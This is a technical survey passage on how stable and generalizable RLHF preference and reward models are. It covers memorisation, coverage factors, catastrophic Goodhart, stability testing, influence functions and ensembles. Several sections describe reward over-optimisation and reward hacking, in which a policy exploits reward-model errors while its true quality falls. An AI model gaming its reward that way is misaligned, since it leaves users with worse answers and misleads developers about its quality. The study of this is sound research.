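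Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for such habits in reward models trained on two public chat-preference datasets, PRISM and COMMUNITY. For each pair of responses, they compared the average predicted probability of the chosen response between models trained with the pair and models trained without it. On unseen pairs, the models relied too heavily on simple features correlated with human preference, such as length and compliance with the request. The evidence on flattery is weaker, since most sycophancy features made little difference in either dataset.

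In PRISM, the strongest influence was which of 21 language models had written a response. People prefer some of these models on average, and the reward models learned that preference from the models' style. They did much worse on unseen pairs where the person had chosen the response from the usually less popular model. This pattern probably depends on thousands of comparisons, so replacing one would not remove it. The memorisation measure is a difference between two averages, so it cannot distinguish pairs that a model always gets right from pairs it always gets wrong. Verhoeven and colleagues therefore also analyse the two averages separately, and a developer should do the same with the two losses behind a generalization gap.

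A preference model of the wrong form can also produce a stable error, even when people label honestly. In the earlier example of cyclic preferences, B beats A, A beats C and C beats B, each with probability 2/3. If 80% of the comparisons are between A and B and the rest are split evenly between the other two pairs, the best Bradley-Terry fit ranks B first, C second and A last. It predicts that B beats C with probability 0.57, although the true probability is 1/3. If the reference policy gives each answer equal probability and β = 0.1, the score-based policy answers B 94% of the time. More comparisons in the same proportions make this result more stable but don't correct it.

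Pukdee and colleagues used synthetic preferences among 16 items to test the effect of more data. They built two sets of preferences with the same best-fitting scores, but only one set fits the Bradley-Terry model.

| Preferences | Comparisons | Error in scores | Error in predicted probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the model | 128 | 0.24 | 0.069 |
| Fit the model | 131,072 | 0.10 | 0.028 |
| Do not fit | 128 | 0.25 | 0.102 |
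| Do not fit | 131,072 | 0.07 | 0.066 |

The last row uses a thousand times more data than the second. Its learned scores are at least as close to their target, but the error in its probabilities is more than twice as large. Part of that is ordinary estimation error, since it was still falling slightly at the largest sample. Pukdee and colleagues also give a way to anticipate the problem. The Bradley-Terry model is appropriate if, for a given prompt, the winning and losing responses are drawn independently. A dataset strongly violates this condition if someone made each winning response by editing the losing one.

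A developer can remove the error caused by the model's form by fitting a matrix of win probabilities instead of scores. In the cyclic example with a uniform reference policy, the equilibrium policy then gives each response probability 1/3, regardless of how often annotators compared each pair. But the matrix would still exactly reproduce the hurried annotators' preference for long answers.

Stability does help against bias that affects few labels. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, mentions robustness to data poisoning as one use of uniform stability, and the same reasoning applies to careless annotators. In the penalised linear model with λ = 0.1 and 10,000 comparisons, flipping one label moves a prediction by at most 0.001. Flipping 100 labels therefore moves it by at most 0.1, and the equilibrium policy by at most 0.05 at β = 1. If the bias reverses 2,000 labels,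 the bound on the prediction's change is 2, which is too large to guarantee anything.

The remedy for a bias that most annotators share is a separate test on careful labels. A random sample of 1,000 carefully labeled comparisons not used in training estimates the policy's loss to within 0.043 with 95% probability. This holds for any policy, stable or not.

### Responses that the comparisons do not cover

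The exchange argument relates performance on the training comparisons to performance on new comparisons from the same distribution. But users see the policy's responses, and optimisation moves the policy towards responses that the preference model rates highly, whether or not annotators saw similar ones.

Pukdee and colleagues show how much the source of the comparisons can matter. They trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, using the same frozen language model for the features. They then tested all four on comparisons from UltraFeedback, a general instruction-following dataset.

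| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback comparisons |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |
| SHP | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% |

The stability bounds for a linear model depend on the number of comparisons, the length of the feature vectors and the training settings. They don't account for how well the comparisons match the test, and the researchers attribute the low scores of the two safety-focused datasets to a poor match.

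Tang and colleagues bound the effect of such a shift. They compare the average objective that a developer computes, using the learned reward and a clipped penalty, with the policy's objective under the true reward and the exact penalty. Suppose the developer samples k responses to each of m prompts and clips the log ratio log(π/π_ref) at ±τ. With probability at least 1 − δ, the difference is at most the sum of three terms:

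- sampling error, (1 + 2βτ)·(√(ln(4/δ)/(2m)) + √(ln(4/δ)/(2mk)));
- reward shift error, C·√L, where L is the reward model's mean squared error on its own training distribution;
- clipping error, β times the average amount by which the size of the log ratio exceeds τ.

The coverage factor C compares the policy's distribution of prompts and responses with the distribution that supplied the reward model's training data. Its square is the average, over the training distribution, of the squared ratio of the policy's probability to the training probability. C equals 1 if the two distributions are the same. The average error under the policy equals the average, over the training distribution, of this ratio times the error, and applying the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality to the second average gives the factor C.

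The bound assumes that learned and true rewards lie between 0 and 1, that the policy produces no output with zero probability under the training distribution, and that C, L and the average size of the log ratio are all finite. It also assumes that the policy is fixed before the developer draws the prompts. A second version allows the choice of policy to depend on the prompts, which adds a complexity term to the sampling error.

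With 10,000 prompts, four responses each, β = 0.1, τ = 5 and δ = 0.05, the sampling error is 0.044. More prompts reduce it but leave the other two terms unchanged. The reward shift term is also hard to evaluate, because L compares the learned reward with a true reward that pairwise labels do not reveal.

The size of C matters because the average error can be tiny despite a complete failure. In an example that is not from the paper, suppose every response to a prompt has a true and learned reward of 0.5, except one with a true reward of 0 and a learned reward of 1. The reference policy, which also supplied the responses for annotation, produces this exception once in a million draws. The root mean squared error √L is then 0.001.

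| β | Probability of the overrated response | C | C·√L | Policy's true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.00015 | 1.01 | 0.001 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.022 | 22 | 0.022 | 0.489 |
| 0.03 | 0.945 | 945 | 0.945 | 0.027 |
| 0.02 | 0.99999 | 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.000 |

The best policy has a true reward of 0.5, so at β = 0.02, training on a reward model with almost no average error produces nearly the worst possible policy. The coverage factor reflects a real effect in this case, since at β = 0.05 and below, C·√L almost exactly equals the amount by which the learned reward exceeds the true reward.

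What fails here is the inference from a small average error on the comparisons to a small error on the policy's outputs. A worst-case ζ doesn't rely on that inference, because it caps the change in every prediction, including predictions about responses nobody compared. The joined bound on the policy's movement therefore needs no coverage factor. (If a developer estimates stability only on held-out comparisons, the factor comes back.)

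But ζ measures the distance between two fitted models, not their distance from the truth. Suppose the reward model overrates the exception because the exception shares a feature with good responses, such as length. Models trained on neighbouring datasets would then give the exception nearly the same score, so ζ could be tiny and the policy would be bad whichever of these datasets was used. A worst-case bound on the reward model's *error* would answer the objection, but stability does not provide one.

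The KL penalty does supply some protection. For rewards between 0 and 1, the exact penalised policy multiplies reference probabilities by weights between 1 and e^(1/β) before rescaling. A standard inequality for the ratio of a mean square to a squared mean then gives

C ≤ cosh(1/(2β)),

where cosh(x) = (eˣ + e⁻ˣ)/2, provided the training responses come from the reference policy and the prompts have the same distribution in both. This cap is 1.13 at β = 1, 1.54 at β = 0.5 and 74 at β = 0.1. A developer with a strong penalty can thus mostly rely on the average error, at the cost of a policy that stays near the reference.

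Differences between the annotated prompts and users' prompts add a separate factor. If coding questions make up 10% of the annotated prompts but half of what users ask, and the mix within each type of prompt is the same, this factor is 1.67. Tang and colleagues show that C is at most the product of the prompt factor and one for the policy's responses. Collecting comparisons of the current policy's responses to current prompts reduces both factors, but also creates the feedback between rounds described earlier.

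Clipping can undo the penalty's protection. In the example, the log ratio of the overrated response has to rise to nearly 14 before the response becomes common, but a penalty clipped at τ = 5 stops increasing once the log ratio reaches 5. At β = 0.1, the policy that exactly maximises the clipped objective gives the overrated response a probability of 0.63, compared with 0.00015 under the exact penalty. Tang and colleagues include this mismatch in their clipping error, which is 0.53 for that policy. They suggest setting τ to balance this error against sampling error, which would clip about 4.4% of the log ratios with the numbers above.

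### Heavy-tailed reward errors

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, drop the last example's assumption of bounded rewards and ask whether a small KL divergence from the reference still limits the damage. Their answer depends on how quickly extreme rewards become rare. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than every exponential e^(−tx) with t > 0.

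The proof uses a policy that raises the total probability of responses with rewards above a high threshold t to c/t. These responses then contribute at least c to the average reward. The policy's KL divergence from the reference policy is about (c/t)·log[(c/t)/q], where q is the reference probability of exceeding t. If the reward has a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence tends to zero as t increases. With an exponential tail, q = e^(−t), the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the divergence approaches c.

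The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, in which the probability of a reward above x is 1/x³, with an exponential tail, in which that probability is e^(−x).

| Threshold t | Share of responses above it after the change | KL divergence, heavy tail | KL divergence, exponential tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 10.0 |
| 10,000,000 | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 10.0 |

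Under the heavy tail, the average learned reward rises by about 15 in every row, but in the last row the policy behaves like the reference in all but one response in a million. If the extreme rewards are errors, the policy is no more useful than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this outcome catastrophic Goodhart, after the saying that when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure.

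This result means that a small divergence from the reference does not guarantee a small average reward error. The formula for the penalised policy also fails when the reward is heavy-tailed, because the normalising sum Z is then infinite at every β. A language model with a length limit has finitely many possible responses, so Z is finite in practice, but a few extreme scores can still dominate it.

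A small ζ does not rule out extreme errors in score-based models, because it barely limits how much score differences can change when predicted probabilities are close to 1. Even if the scores hardly change between refits, both models can make the same extreme errors.

However, the penalised linear model, which has a proven cap on ζ, also has bounded scores. Setting all its weights to zero gives a training objective of log 2, so the fitted weights have length at most √(2·log 2/λ). With B = 1 and λ = 0.1, no two scores for a prompt differ by more than about 7.4. The preference game also avoids the problem, because win probabilities lie between 0 and 1. By Pinsker's inequality, a KL divergence of 0.0024 can raise the average win probability against a fixed opponent by at most 0.035. Bounded scores still allow smaller failures, as the example of the overrated response shows.

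Kwa and colleagues also tested whether real reward models have heavy tails. The rewards that Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model, gave to 16,000 responses from a Llama chat model looked roughly normally distributed. An adversarial search found higher-scoring text, but a policy that produced the best result 1% of the time would have a large KL divergence, about 13, and would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible texts, and the models are small by current standards, so this is moderate evidence about reward models in general.

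Kwa and colleagues prove that weakening the penalty raises average quality without limit if the error is light-tailed and independent of the response's true quality, and if quality has no upper limit. They think independence fails in practice, and that this could explain the over-optimisation that other researchers have measured with apparently light-tailed rewards.

One of their examples shows how much it matters whether the error is independent of quality. Quality V follows a standard normal distribution. The error is normal with mean zero and variance 4 when V lies between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. Selecting for an extremely high learned reward, the sum of quality and error, then picks responses of middling quality with large errors. They state that average quality tends to 0, but the limit should be 1, because among the responses with errors, those with V near 1 need the smallest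 error to reach a high learned reward. With either limit, average quality stops improving even though the error has mean zero at every level of quality.

### Preferences that few people hold

Bias, shift and heavy tails are compatible with stability. Rare preferences raise a different problem, because stability itself can make the policy worse.

Feldman models data as a mixture of many subpopulations, such as photographs of different bird species, whose frequencies have a long tail. In a sample of n records, many subpopulations appear exactly once. If such a subpopulation has a frequency of around 1/n, fitting its single record improves predictions on a noticeable share of new data. If it is far rarer, fitting the record gains almost nothing. The two cases look the same in the sample, so a learner has to fit both kinds of record to get the benefit of the first.

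He proves that when a record is the only one from its subpopulation, failing to fit it raises the learner's expected error by the expected frequency of a subpopulation seen once. That frequency is about 0.47/n for n = 50,000 records drawn from 50,000 subpopulations, where the i-th most common subpopulation has a frequency proportional to 1/i. About 17% of these records are the only ones from their subpopulation. With two equally likely labels, his figures imply the following comparison.

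| Learner | Error on the sample | Error on new data | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fits every record | 0% | 8.5% | 8.5 points |
| Guesses on records that are the only one of their kind | 8.5% | 12.5% | 4 points |

The learner with the smaller gap is worse on new data. A uniformly stable learner has to resemble the one in the second row, because Feldman shows that if one record can change any prediction by at most γ, memorisation is also at most γ. He defines memorisation as how much including a record in the training data raises the probability of predicting its label correctly.

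The theorem depends on its model of the data. *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, a 2025 survey, says it is unclear how far such necessity results extend to typical datasets. There is some experimental support, however. Feldman reports that in later work with Chiyuan Zhang, removing memorised examples from image datasets significantly reduced accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle combinations of rare features.

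Whether the argument carries over to annotators depends on what is rare. Suppose 95% of people prefer A to B on a common prompt and the other 5% prefer B. Memorising the minority's labels would not help a preference model that sees only the prompt and the responses, because its best prediction is that anyone prefers A with probability 0.95. In Feldman's model these labels would count as noise, and he notes that memorising mislabelled records from a well-represented subpopulation can do harm. The equilibrium policy at β = 0.1 gives A with probability 0.989, so the minority almost always gets the answer it likes less. To serve both groups, the model needs some information about who is asking.

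Feldman's argument applies better if the rare preference comes with a recognisable kind of prompt or user. Even then, preferences differ from bird names because people within a group disagree. Suppose a fraction a of the group agrees on the better response, and the developer doesn't know in advance which response that is. After one label, the best estimate of the probability that another member will choose the same response is a² + (1 − a)². If the label had gone the other way, the estimate for that response would have been one minus this, so changing the label moves the best prediction by (2a − 1)².

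| Agreement within the group, a | Movement of the best prediction when the label flips | Squared error added by a cap of ζ = 0.002 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.249 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.102 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.015 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.0004 |

These shifts do not shrink as the total dataset grows. So Feldman's conflict between stability and accuracy carries over when a rare group largely agrees, but nearly disappears when the group is divided. His version with noisy labels shows the same tendency, because it multiplies the added error from not fitting a record by the margin of confidence in its label.

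Limiting memorisation also raises error more for some groups than for others. In one of Feldman's examples, two groups have equally varied problems with ten possible labels, but one supplies 50,000 records and the other 10,000. Limiting memorisation to 1/2 adds about 1.5 percentage points of error for the larger group and 3.5 for the smaller.

Letting a preference model memorise more would not necessarily help minorities. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models memorised easy pairs, where the person strongly preferred one response, when memorising difficult and controversial pairs would have been more useful. In COMMUNITY, the models did much worse on held-out users with at most a secondary education, and memorised this group's preferences more. Nearly all these users came from a second recruitment wave, and the researchers interpret the result as memorisation of a quirk of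 the dataset. The group could also have distinct preferences that the models cannot learn from the other data.

One label is not enough to answer such a question. *SoK* (2023), a survey of memorisation in machine learning, points out that mislabelled records and useful records from rare subpopulations look statistically the same during training. Developers have responded in opposite ways. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), a paper on image generators, treats minority labels as a source of harm and reduces their influence. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a separate reward model for each minority, using only the comparisons where the minority's label disagrees with a global reward model.

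That filter also concentrates labelling errors. Suppose a minority truly differs from the majority on 10% of comparisons, its annotators mislabel 10% at random, and the global model always predicts the majority's choice. The filter keeps the 9% of comparisons that are correctly labelled differences and another 9% where the groups agree but the label is wrong, so half of the retained labels are errors. A separate model also trains on fewer comparisons. With 500, the upper bound on ζ for the penalised linear model is 0.04 instead of 0.002.

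The best remedy is to collect more comparisons from the group. If a model predicts the observed frequency from 100 comparisons of one kind, flipping one label changes its prediction by 0.01, and the model fits the group's preference well. Stability conflicts with fitting preferences that are rare in the *dataset*, but a developer can oversample people whose views are rare in the population. This fails only for preferences so scattered that nobody can find more people who hold them.

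### What stability bounds

The trained policy's shortfall from the best policy is the sum of three parts: the trained policy's generalization gap, the amount by which its loss on the sample exceeds the best policy's, and the best policy's loss on the sample minus its loss on new data. The last part averages to zero because the best policy does not depend on the sample. The expected shortfall is therefore at most γₙ if the trained policy does at least as well as the best policy on the sample, measured by losses that reflect true preferences and include the KL penalty. The two-step pipeline may not meet this condition because it optimises against learned preferences.

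| Quantity | Does stability bound it? | What else the bound needs |
|---|---|---|
| Preference model's error on new comparisons | With a further premise | A low error on the training comparisons. For the linear example with 10,000 comparisons, the expected log loss on new ones is at most 0.008 higher. |
| Policy's generalization gap | Alone | Nothing beyond the conditions of the joined bound, including independent comparisons and new ones from the same distribution. |
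| Excess of learned over true reward on the policy's outputs | Not at all | An accurate reward model and good coverage of the policy's outputs, or a cap on the reward error for every response. |
| Shortfall from the best policy, penalty included | With a further premise | A policy that matches the best one on the sample when true preferences determine the loss. |

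## How stable real preference models are, and what makes them more stable

The joined bound needs a value for ζ. A proof supplies one for a linear model with a penalty, but someone would have to measure it for a deep preference model. Horwitz and colleagues assume a cap on ζ without estimating it, and nobody seems to have published a direct measurement of ζ for a language-model preference model. The memorisation study by Verhoeven and colleagues comes closest, because any difference between their models trained with and without a pair is a lower bound on ζ at that sample size.

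### Measuring ζ and K by retraining

To measure ζ, a developer would fit the preference model, replace one comparison, fit again with the same initial weights and batch order, and compare the predicted probabilities. The test pairs have to include the replaced pair, because a model that memorises may change its predictions only there. Each such experiment gives a lower bound on ζ.

The random choices should stay fixed because a new seed also changes the predictions. Suppose predictions vary across seeds with a standard deviation of 0.05, while replacing the comparison changes them by 0.002. With independent seeds, reducing the standard error of the difference to 0.001 would take about 5,000 runs on each dataset.

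Randomly replacing comparisons can easily miss the sensitive ones. If one comparison in a thousand has a large effect, 100 random replacements have about a 10% chance of including one. If none of the 100 moves a prediction by more than 0.05, the developer can be 95% confident that at most 3% of all replacements would do so, but ζ could still be 1.

The average effect of changing one training record is easier to estimate than the worst-case effect. But a developer with held-out comparisons can measure the generalization gap directly from one training run. Retraining is more useful for questions about single records, such as how much one malicious label could change the model.

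K is easier to measure. The developer optimises a policy against each of two preference models and estimates the total variation distance between the resulting policies, π and π′. This distance equals the average, over responses y drawn from π, of 1 − π′(y)/π(y), counting negative values as zero. The developer can compute both probabilities for any sampled response, and each averaged value lies between 0 and 1, so 10,000 samples give a standard error of at most 0.005. This estimates the average distance over prompts, which can be much smaller than the distance on the most sensitive prompt.

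### Why samples cannot certify a worst case

Kim and Barber (2021), in *Black-box tests for algorithmic stability*, ask what a tester can learn by running a training procedure on various datasets without analysing how it works. They call uniform stability unsuitable for statistical inference because it must hold for every possible dataset. They test for a weaker property, which requires that deleting one training record change the prediction on a fresh input by more than a set tolerance in at most a fraction δ of cases.

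Their simplest test splits the available data into κ separate datasets of n records. It trains on each with and without the last record and counts the large changes. Suppose the tester wants at most a probability α of certifying an unstable procedure, whatever the procedure and the data distribution. Kim and Barber prove that no black-box test can then certify a stable procedure with probability above

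α·((1 − δ*)/(1 − δ))^κ,

where δ* is the true share of large changes. The table shows this limit (which the simple test attains) for a perfectly stable procedure, with α = 0.05 and δ = 0.1.

| Separate datasets of size n | Chance of certifying a perfectly stable procedure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.41 |
| 28 | 0.96 |

A developer with 280,000 comparisons could therefore certify a procedure that trains on 10,000. But they would normally want to train on all 280,000, and at that size the test is hardly better than guessing.

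The proof alters the training procedure so that it returns a corrupted model if the training data contains one particular record and behaves normally otherwise. A test that never uses that record can't distinguish the altered procedure from the original. Restricting the fitted models to a simple class, such as linear functions, hardly helps, because the training procedure can still be arbitrarily complicated.

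The original proof requires infinitely many possible inputs or labels. Luo and Barber (2024), in *Is Algorithmic Stability Testable?*, extend it to finite sets and to testers with limited computing power. The same formula applies with κ replaced by the number of full-size training runs the tester can complete, so 28 datasets' worth of data would not help a developer who could complete only five runs. They also show that when data is scarce, certification requires a nearly exhaustive search of the possible records.

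A preference label has only two values, so a tester can try both. There are far too many possible prompts and response pairs to try them all, so the limit for inputs still applies. That limit covers labelled and unlabelled inputs together, so it leaves open whether a better test could use unlabelled response pairs to make up for scarce labels.

Passing such a test would not show that ζ is small, because the learner that stores every comparison would pass easily even though its ζ is 1.

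The limits apply only to testers who know nothing about the procedure. Luo and Barber suggest studying partly transparent procedures, in which a complicated algorithm builds features and a simple regression uses them. A preference model with frozen lower layers and a penalised last layer is one example. If its features do not depend on the comparisons, the linear bound on ζ applies to it without any testing.

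### Influence functions

Retraining for every comparison is expensive, so researchers often approximate its effect with influence functions, the tool that Gauthier and colleagues used. For any quantity f that depends on the fitted weights, deleting record i changes f by about

(1/n)·∇f·H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ,

with the record's gradient ∇ℓᵢ and the second-derivative matrix H as before. If f is the predicted probability for a pair of responses, this gives an estimate of how sensitive that prediction is to record i.

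In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to reward models built on Llama-3-8B and trained for four epochs on 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. They trained only a small add-on of 42 million weights, but H was still too large to invert. They approximated the inverse using dot products of gradients, and compressed each gradient from 160 MB to 256 KB.

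In one experiment, researchers flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour long answers, or 4.17% to favour flattering ones, then used influence estimates to find the flipped labels. The estimates measured how each comparison affected the loss on a validation set chosen to expose the bias, such as 2,629 pairs in which the better answer was short. This method detected flipped labels better than asking GPT-4o or looking for outliers. Annotators judged that 47 of 100 comparisons the method flagged in the original data were mislabelled.

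*How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that more than 25% of the labels in popular datasets such as this one are noisy. For comparison with the last figure, a random selection might therefore have contained 25 or more bad labels.

Min and colleagues rank comparisons by their effect on an average loss, in which increases for some pairs cancel decreases for others. They don't give a value for ζ, which is the largest change for any pair. Replacing f with single predictions and retraining to check the most extreme cases would give a lower bound on ζ.

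A search that uses the influence formula to estimate the effect of deleting each comparison could overlook memorised labels. Suppose the score difference u between two responses depends on a single comparison, and the model minimises log(1 + e^(−u)) + 0.005u². The fitted value is u = 3.36, which gives the winner a probability of 0.966. Deleting the comparison lowers that probability to 0.5, a change of 0.47. The influence formula gives a change of only 0.026, because the loss on a well-fitted comparison is almost flat. Flipping the label instead changes the probability by 0.93, and the formula gives 0.76. Developers searching for sensitive comparisons should therefore estimate the effect of flipping labels rather than deleting them.

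### Leaderboards that a few votes can change

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, use an approximation of this kind to find influential votes in leaderboards that rank language models by fitting Bradley-Terry scores to people's votes between two models' answers. They then refit the scores without the influential votes to check the result. On Chatbot Arena, a public site that collects such votes, removing 0.003% of them changed the top-ranked model. In a dataset of 50,000 votes, that would be one or two.

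Each reported change of ranking is certain because it was checked by refitting the model exactly, though the approximation may miss other changes. Rankings from MT-bench, a set of constructed prompts judged by experts, were notably more robust. Rankings based on human votes were not systematically more or less sensitive than those based on AI judges.

This result isn't good evidence of a large ζ, because it depends mainly on how the leaderboard uses the scores. The ranking changes only because the top two scores are almost equal. Suppose a model has 5,000 votes against evenly matched opponents whose scores are fixed. Removing one vote changes its score by about 0.0004, or 0.16 points on the scale that Chatbot Arena displays, and changes a predicted win probability by about 0.0001.

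Choosing the top-ranked model is like optimising a policy without a penalty, which is a map with no finite K. The study therefore shows that a very stable fit can still lead to an unstable choice. If a policy instead chose among the models using the penalised formula at β = 0.1, the same vote would change it by at most 0.001 in total variation. A reward model for language-model responses has far more parameters and usually only one label per pair, so its ζ could be much larger than the leaderboard's.

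### Other seeds, noisy labels and over-optimisation

Researchers often train several reward models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) compares ensembles whose members differ only in the fine-tuning seed with ensembles whose members also come from separate pretraining runs. The comparisons stay fixed in both kinds of ensemble, so disagreement between members doesn't measure ζ or K. Models trained with different seeds may disagree even if replacing a comparison has almost no effect, and they may agree closely even if they have all memorised every label.

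Disagreement between models trained on independent *datasets* gives a lower bound on ζ. By the Efron-Stein inequality, the variance of a prediction across datasets is at most nζ²/2. If models trained on separate samples of 10,000 comparisons give predictions with a standard deviation of 0.05, ζ must be at least 0.0007. The bound is weak. A prediction between 0 and 1 has a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so at that sample size the lower bound can't exceed about 0.007, however large ζ is.

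Im and Li (2025) study how direct preference optimisation and related methods behave when many labels change at once, with each label flipped with probability ε. They use an idealised model in which prompts fall into two clusters with opposite preferences. They prove that if the clusters are well separated and the dataset is large, the error rate on new comparisons stays close to zero until ε gets near 1/2. When the clusters overlap more, tolerating the same noise takes much more data.

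Im and Li train Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's datasets of statements about personality and views, and see the same dependence on how well the data separates. Preferences in these datasets are unusually easy to tell apart. With 4,096 embedding dimensions and the tight clusters they measure, the exponential factor in their bound is below e^(−10,000), which is too small to be a realistic error rate for human preferences.

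Preference models' tolerance of many flipped labels is encouraging, but it barely constrains ζ. If flipping 2,500 labels lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points, at least one flip must lower it by 0.004 points or more, but a single flip could cause most of the drop.

The theorem's limit on training time is more informative. The earlier bound for gradient descent applies to direct preference optimisation when responses are one token long, only the last layer is trained and embeddings have length 1. Together, the bound and the time limit imply that one comparison can move the policy by at most about 1/(βn) in total variation, or 0.001 at β = 0.1 and n = 10,000. This stability comes from stopping training early, so it would hold for any labels.

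Aouad and colleagues studied over-optimisation with a gold reward model. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) measured it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with known answers, in a policy trained on other language models' judgements of its solutions. Accuracy rose at first, then fell while the reward kept rising. Neither study replaced a comparison and retrained, so the results concern errors in the reward and are not evidence about ζ or K.

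Horwitz and colleagues test whether risk-sensitive training improves a policy's results on its worst prompts, but they do not measure ζ either. On the worst eighth of 100 random prompts, the best risk-sensitive policy won 37.1% of comparisons on both preference and safety, against 27.1% for the matching policy without risk adjustment. The reported uncertainty on each figure is roughly 10 points.

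Their Appendix L calls policies consistent, meaning that one policy's responses to the same prompt vary little, and calls their training stable, meaning that the training curves are well behaved. Neither term refers to uniform stability there. The policies in the main comparison share the same judge model, so no preference model was refitted. A policy that nearly always gives the same answer could even be more sensitive to the preference model, if two answers are nearly tied and the penalty is weak.

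### Making the fit less sensitive

For the linear model, a stronger penalty on the weights lowers ζ in proportion, and fewer passes through the data lower the bound for stochastic gradient descent. Both changes make the model fit its labels less closely, which can increase its bias.

Averaging several models is another option. If a developer splits the comparisons into ten separate parts, trains one model on each and averages the predicted probabilities, replacing one comparison affects only one of the ten models. The average then changes by at most a tenth as much as that model's prediction. The table compares this average with a single model trained on all 10,000 comparisons.

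| Fitting procedure | ζ for one model, at most | ζ for the average of ten, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, λ = 0.1 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Linear, λ = 1/√(comparisons per model) | 0.02 | 0.0063 |
| Memorises every label | 1 | 0.1 |

In the first row, averaging does not help, because each small model is ten times more sensitive. The gain in the second row comes entirely from the stronger penalty that the rule gives a smaller dataset, and a single model with that penalty would have the same bound. The last row is a real improvement, because the bound holds for any procedure, but each model learns from only a tenth of the data.

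Bagging, which trains each model on an overlapping random subset, wastes less data. Luo and Barber, citing Soloff and others, list it among the standard ways to stabilise a black-box procedure, and note that subsampling can reduce statistical efficiency. If each subset contains m of the n comparisons, each comparison appears in a fraction m/n of the subsets, so replacing it moves the average prediction by at most m/n. This bound is 0.5 when each subset contains half the data. To guarantee a bound of 0.002 for a model that memorises, each subset could contain only 20 of 10,000 comparisons.

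The bound for a *typical* comparison is much better. Deleting a comparison changes the bagged prediction for a fixed pair in proportion to the covariance between a single model's prediction and whether its subset contains that comparison. A prediction between 0 and 1 has variance at most 1/4, so it cannot covary strongly with all 10,000 comparisons at once. Adding up the squared covariances shows that the root mean square effect of a deletion is at most

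½·√(m/((n − m)(n − 1))).

For half-size subsets and n = 10,000, this is 0.005. It falls as 1/√n for any fitting procedure, including deep networks. This proves the rate that Horwitz and colleagues assume, but only for the average over comparisons.

That is not enough to bound the generalization gap, which depends on how each comparison affects the prediction for its own pair. Suppose every model in the bag memorises its labels and predicts 1/2 for pairs it has not seen. The bagged model gives each recorded winner a probability of 0.75, which falls to 0.25 if the label is flipped. Flipping any label therefore has a large effect on the prediction for its own pair but barely changes the average, because each comparison affects only one pair.

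Training all the models on the *full* dataset with different seeds reduces ζ even less, because if each model memorises its training labels, flipping one label changes them all. Such ensembles are mainly used to reduce errors in the reward. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) bounds the difference in expected reward between two optimised policies by the distance between their reward functions, measured on the base model's responses. It uses this bound to derive how fast an averaged ensemble converges. Applied to two refits of the same reward model, the bound would act as an average-case version of K.

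Averaging cannot remove an error that the models share. If the models share an error of 0.2 and each also has an independent error with standard deviation 0.3, averaging ten of them reduces the typical error only from 0.36 to 0.22. *Helping or Herding?* reports several cases of reward hacking that ensembles did not prevent, and *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* found that an ensemble of evaluators made the reward smoother but led to the same late decline in accuracy.

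Stability also depends on how the developer combines the models' scores. Some ensembles use the lowest score, to be cautious about responses on which the models disagree. With ten models trained on separate parts of the data, replacing one comparison can then change the combined score by as much as it changes the affected model's score, rather than by a tenth of that, as with averaging. This can make the ensemble more sensitive than a single model trained on all the data.

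### The layout of comparisons

Qiu and colleagues propose generating responses as a tree, in which several continuations branch from the same opening text, and comparing randomly chosen pairs of complete responses. Because responses share openings, comparing two of them also gives information about others. Under the assumptions of their model, this reduces the uncertainty in learned rewards by a factor of up to order log n/log log n, which is about 4 at n = 10,000, ignoring constants. Policies trained with these reward models won an average of 65% of comparisons with the baselines across three tasks.

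Less uncertainty does not imply a smaller ζ. A simpler example of this has 100 equally good responses, each with its own fitted score, and 9,900 comparisons.

| Layout | Standard error of the most uncertain score difference | Largest change in a prediction when one label flips |
|---|---|---|
| A chain, with each neighbouring pair compared 100 times | 2.0 | 0.01 |
| All 4,950 pairs compared twice | 0.2 | 0.01 |

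The second layout makes the scores ten times more precise but doesn't change the average effect of a label on the prediction for its own pair. For small changes around evenly matched scores, flipping a label moves that prediction by an average of (responses − 1)/(comparisons), which here is 99/9,900, or 0.01. This average is the same for every layout that connects all the responses. A developer can lower it only by collecting more comparisons per response or by sharing parameters between responses.

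The layout controls how evenly the sensitivity is spread. In the example of Zhu and colleagues, with 1,000 comparisons of one pair and one of another, the average sensitivity is 0.002, but the lone comparison can move the prediction for its pair by 1. Avoiding such lone comparisons lowers ζ. However, the comparisons in a tree of responses are not independent, so the exchange argument has to treat the whole tree as the record being replaced.

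### Guarantees that skip K

Differential privacy limits how much one record can change the probability of any outcome of training. For two neighbouring datasets, the probabilities that training produces a preference model in any given set differ by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is the privacy parameter (not Im and Li's noise rate). The predicted probability for any pair, averaged over the training randomness, therefore changes by at most tanh(ε/2).

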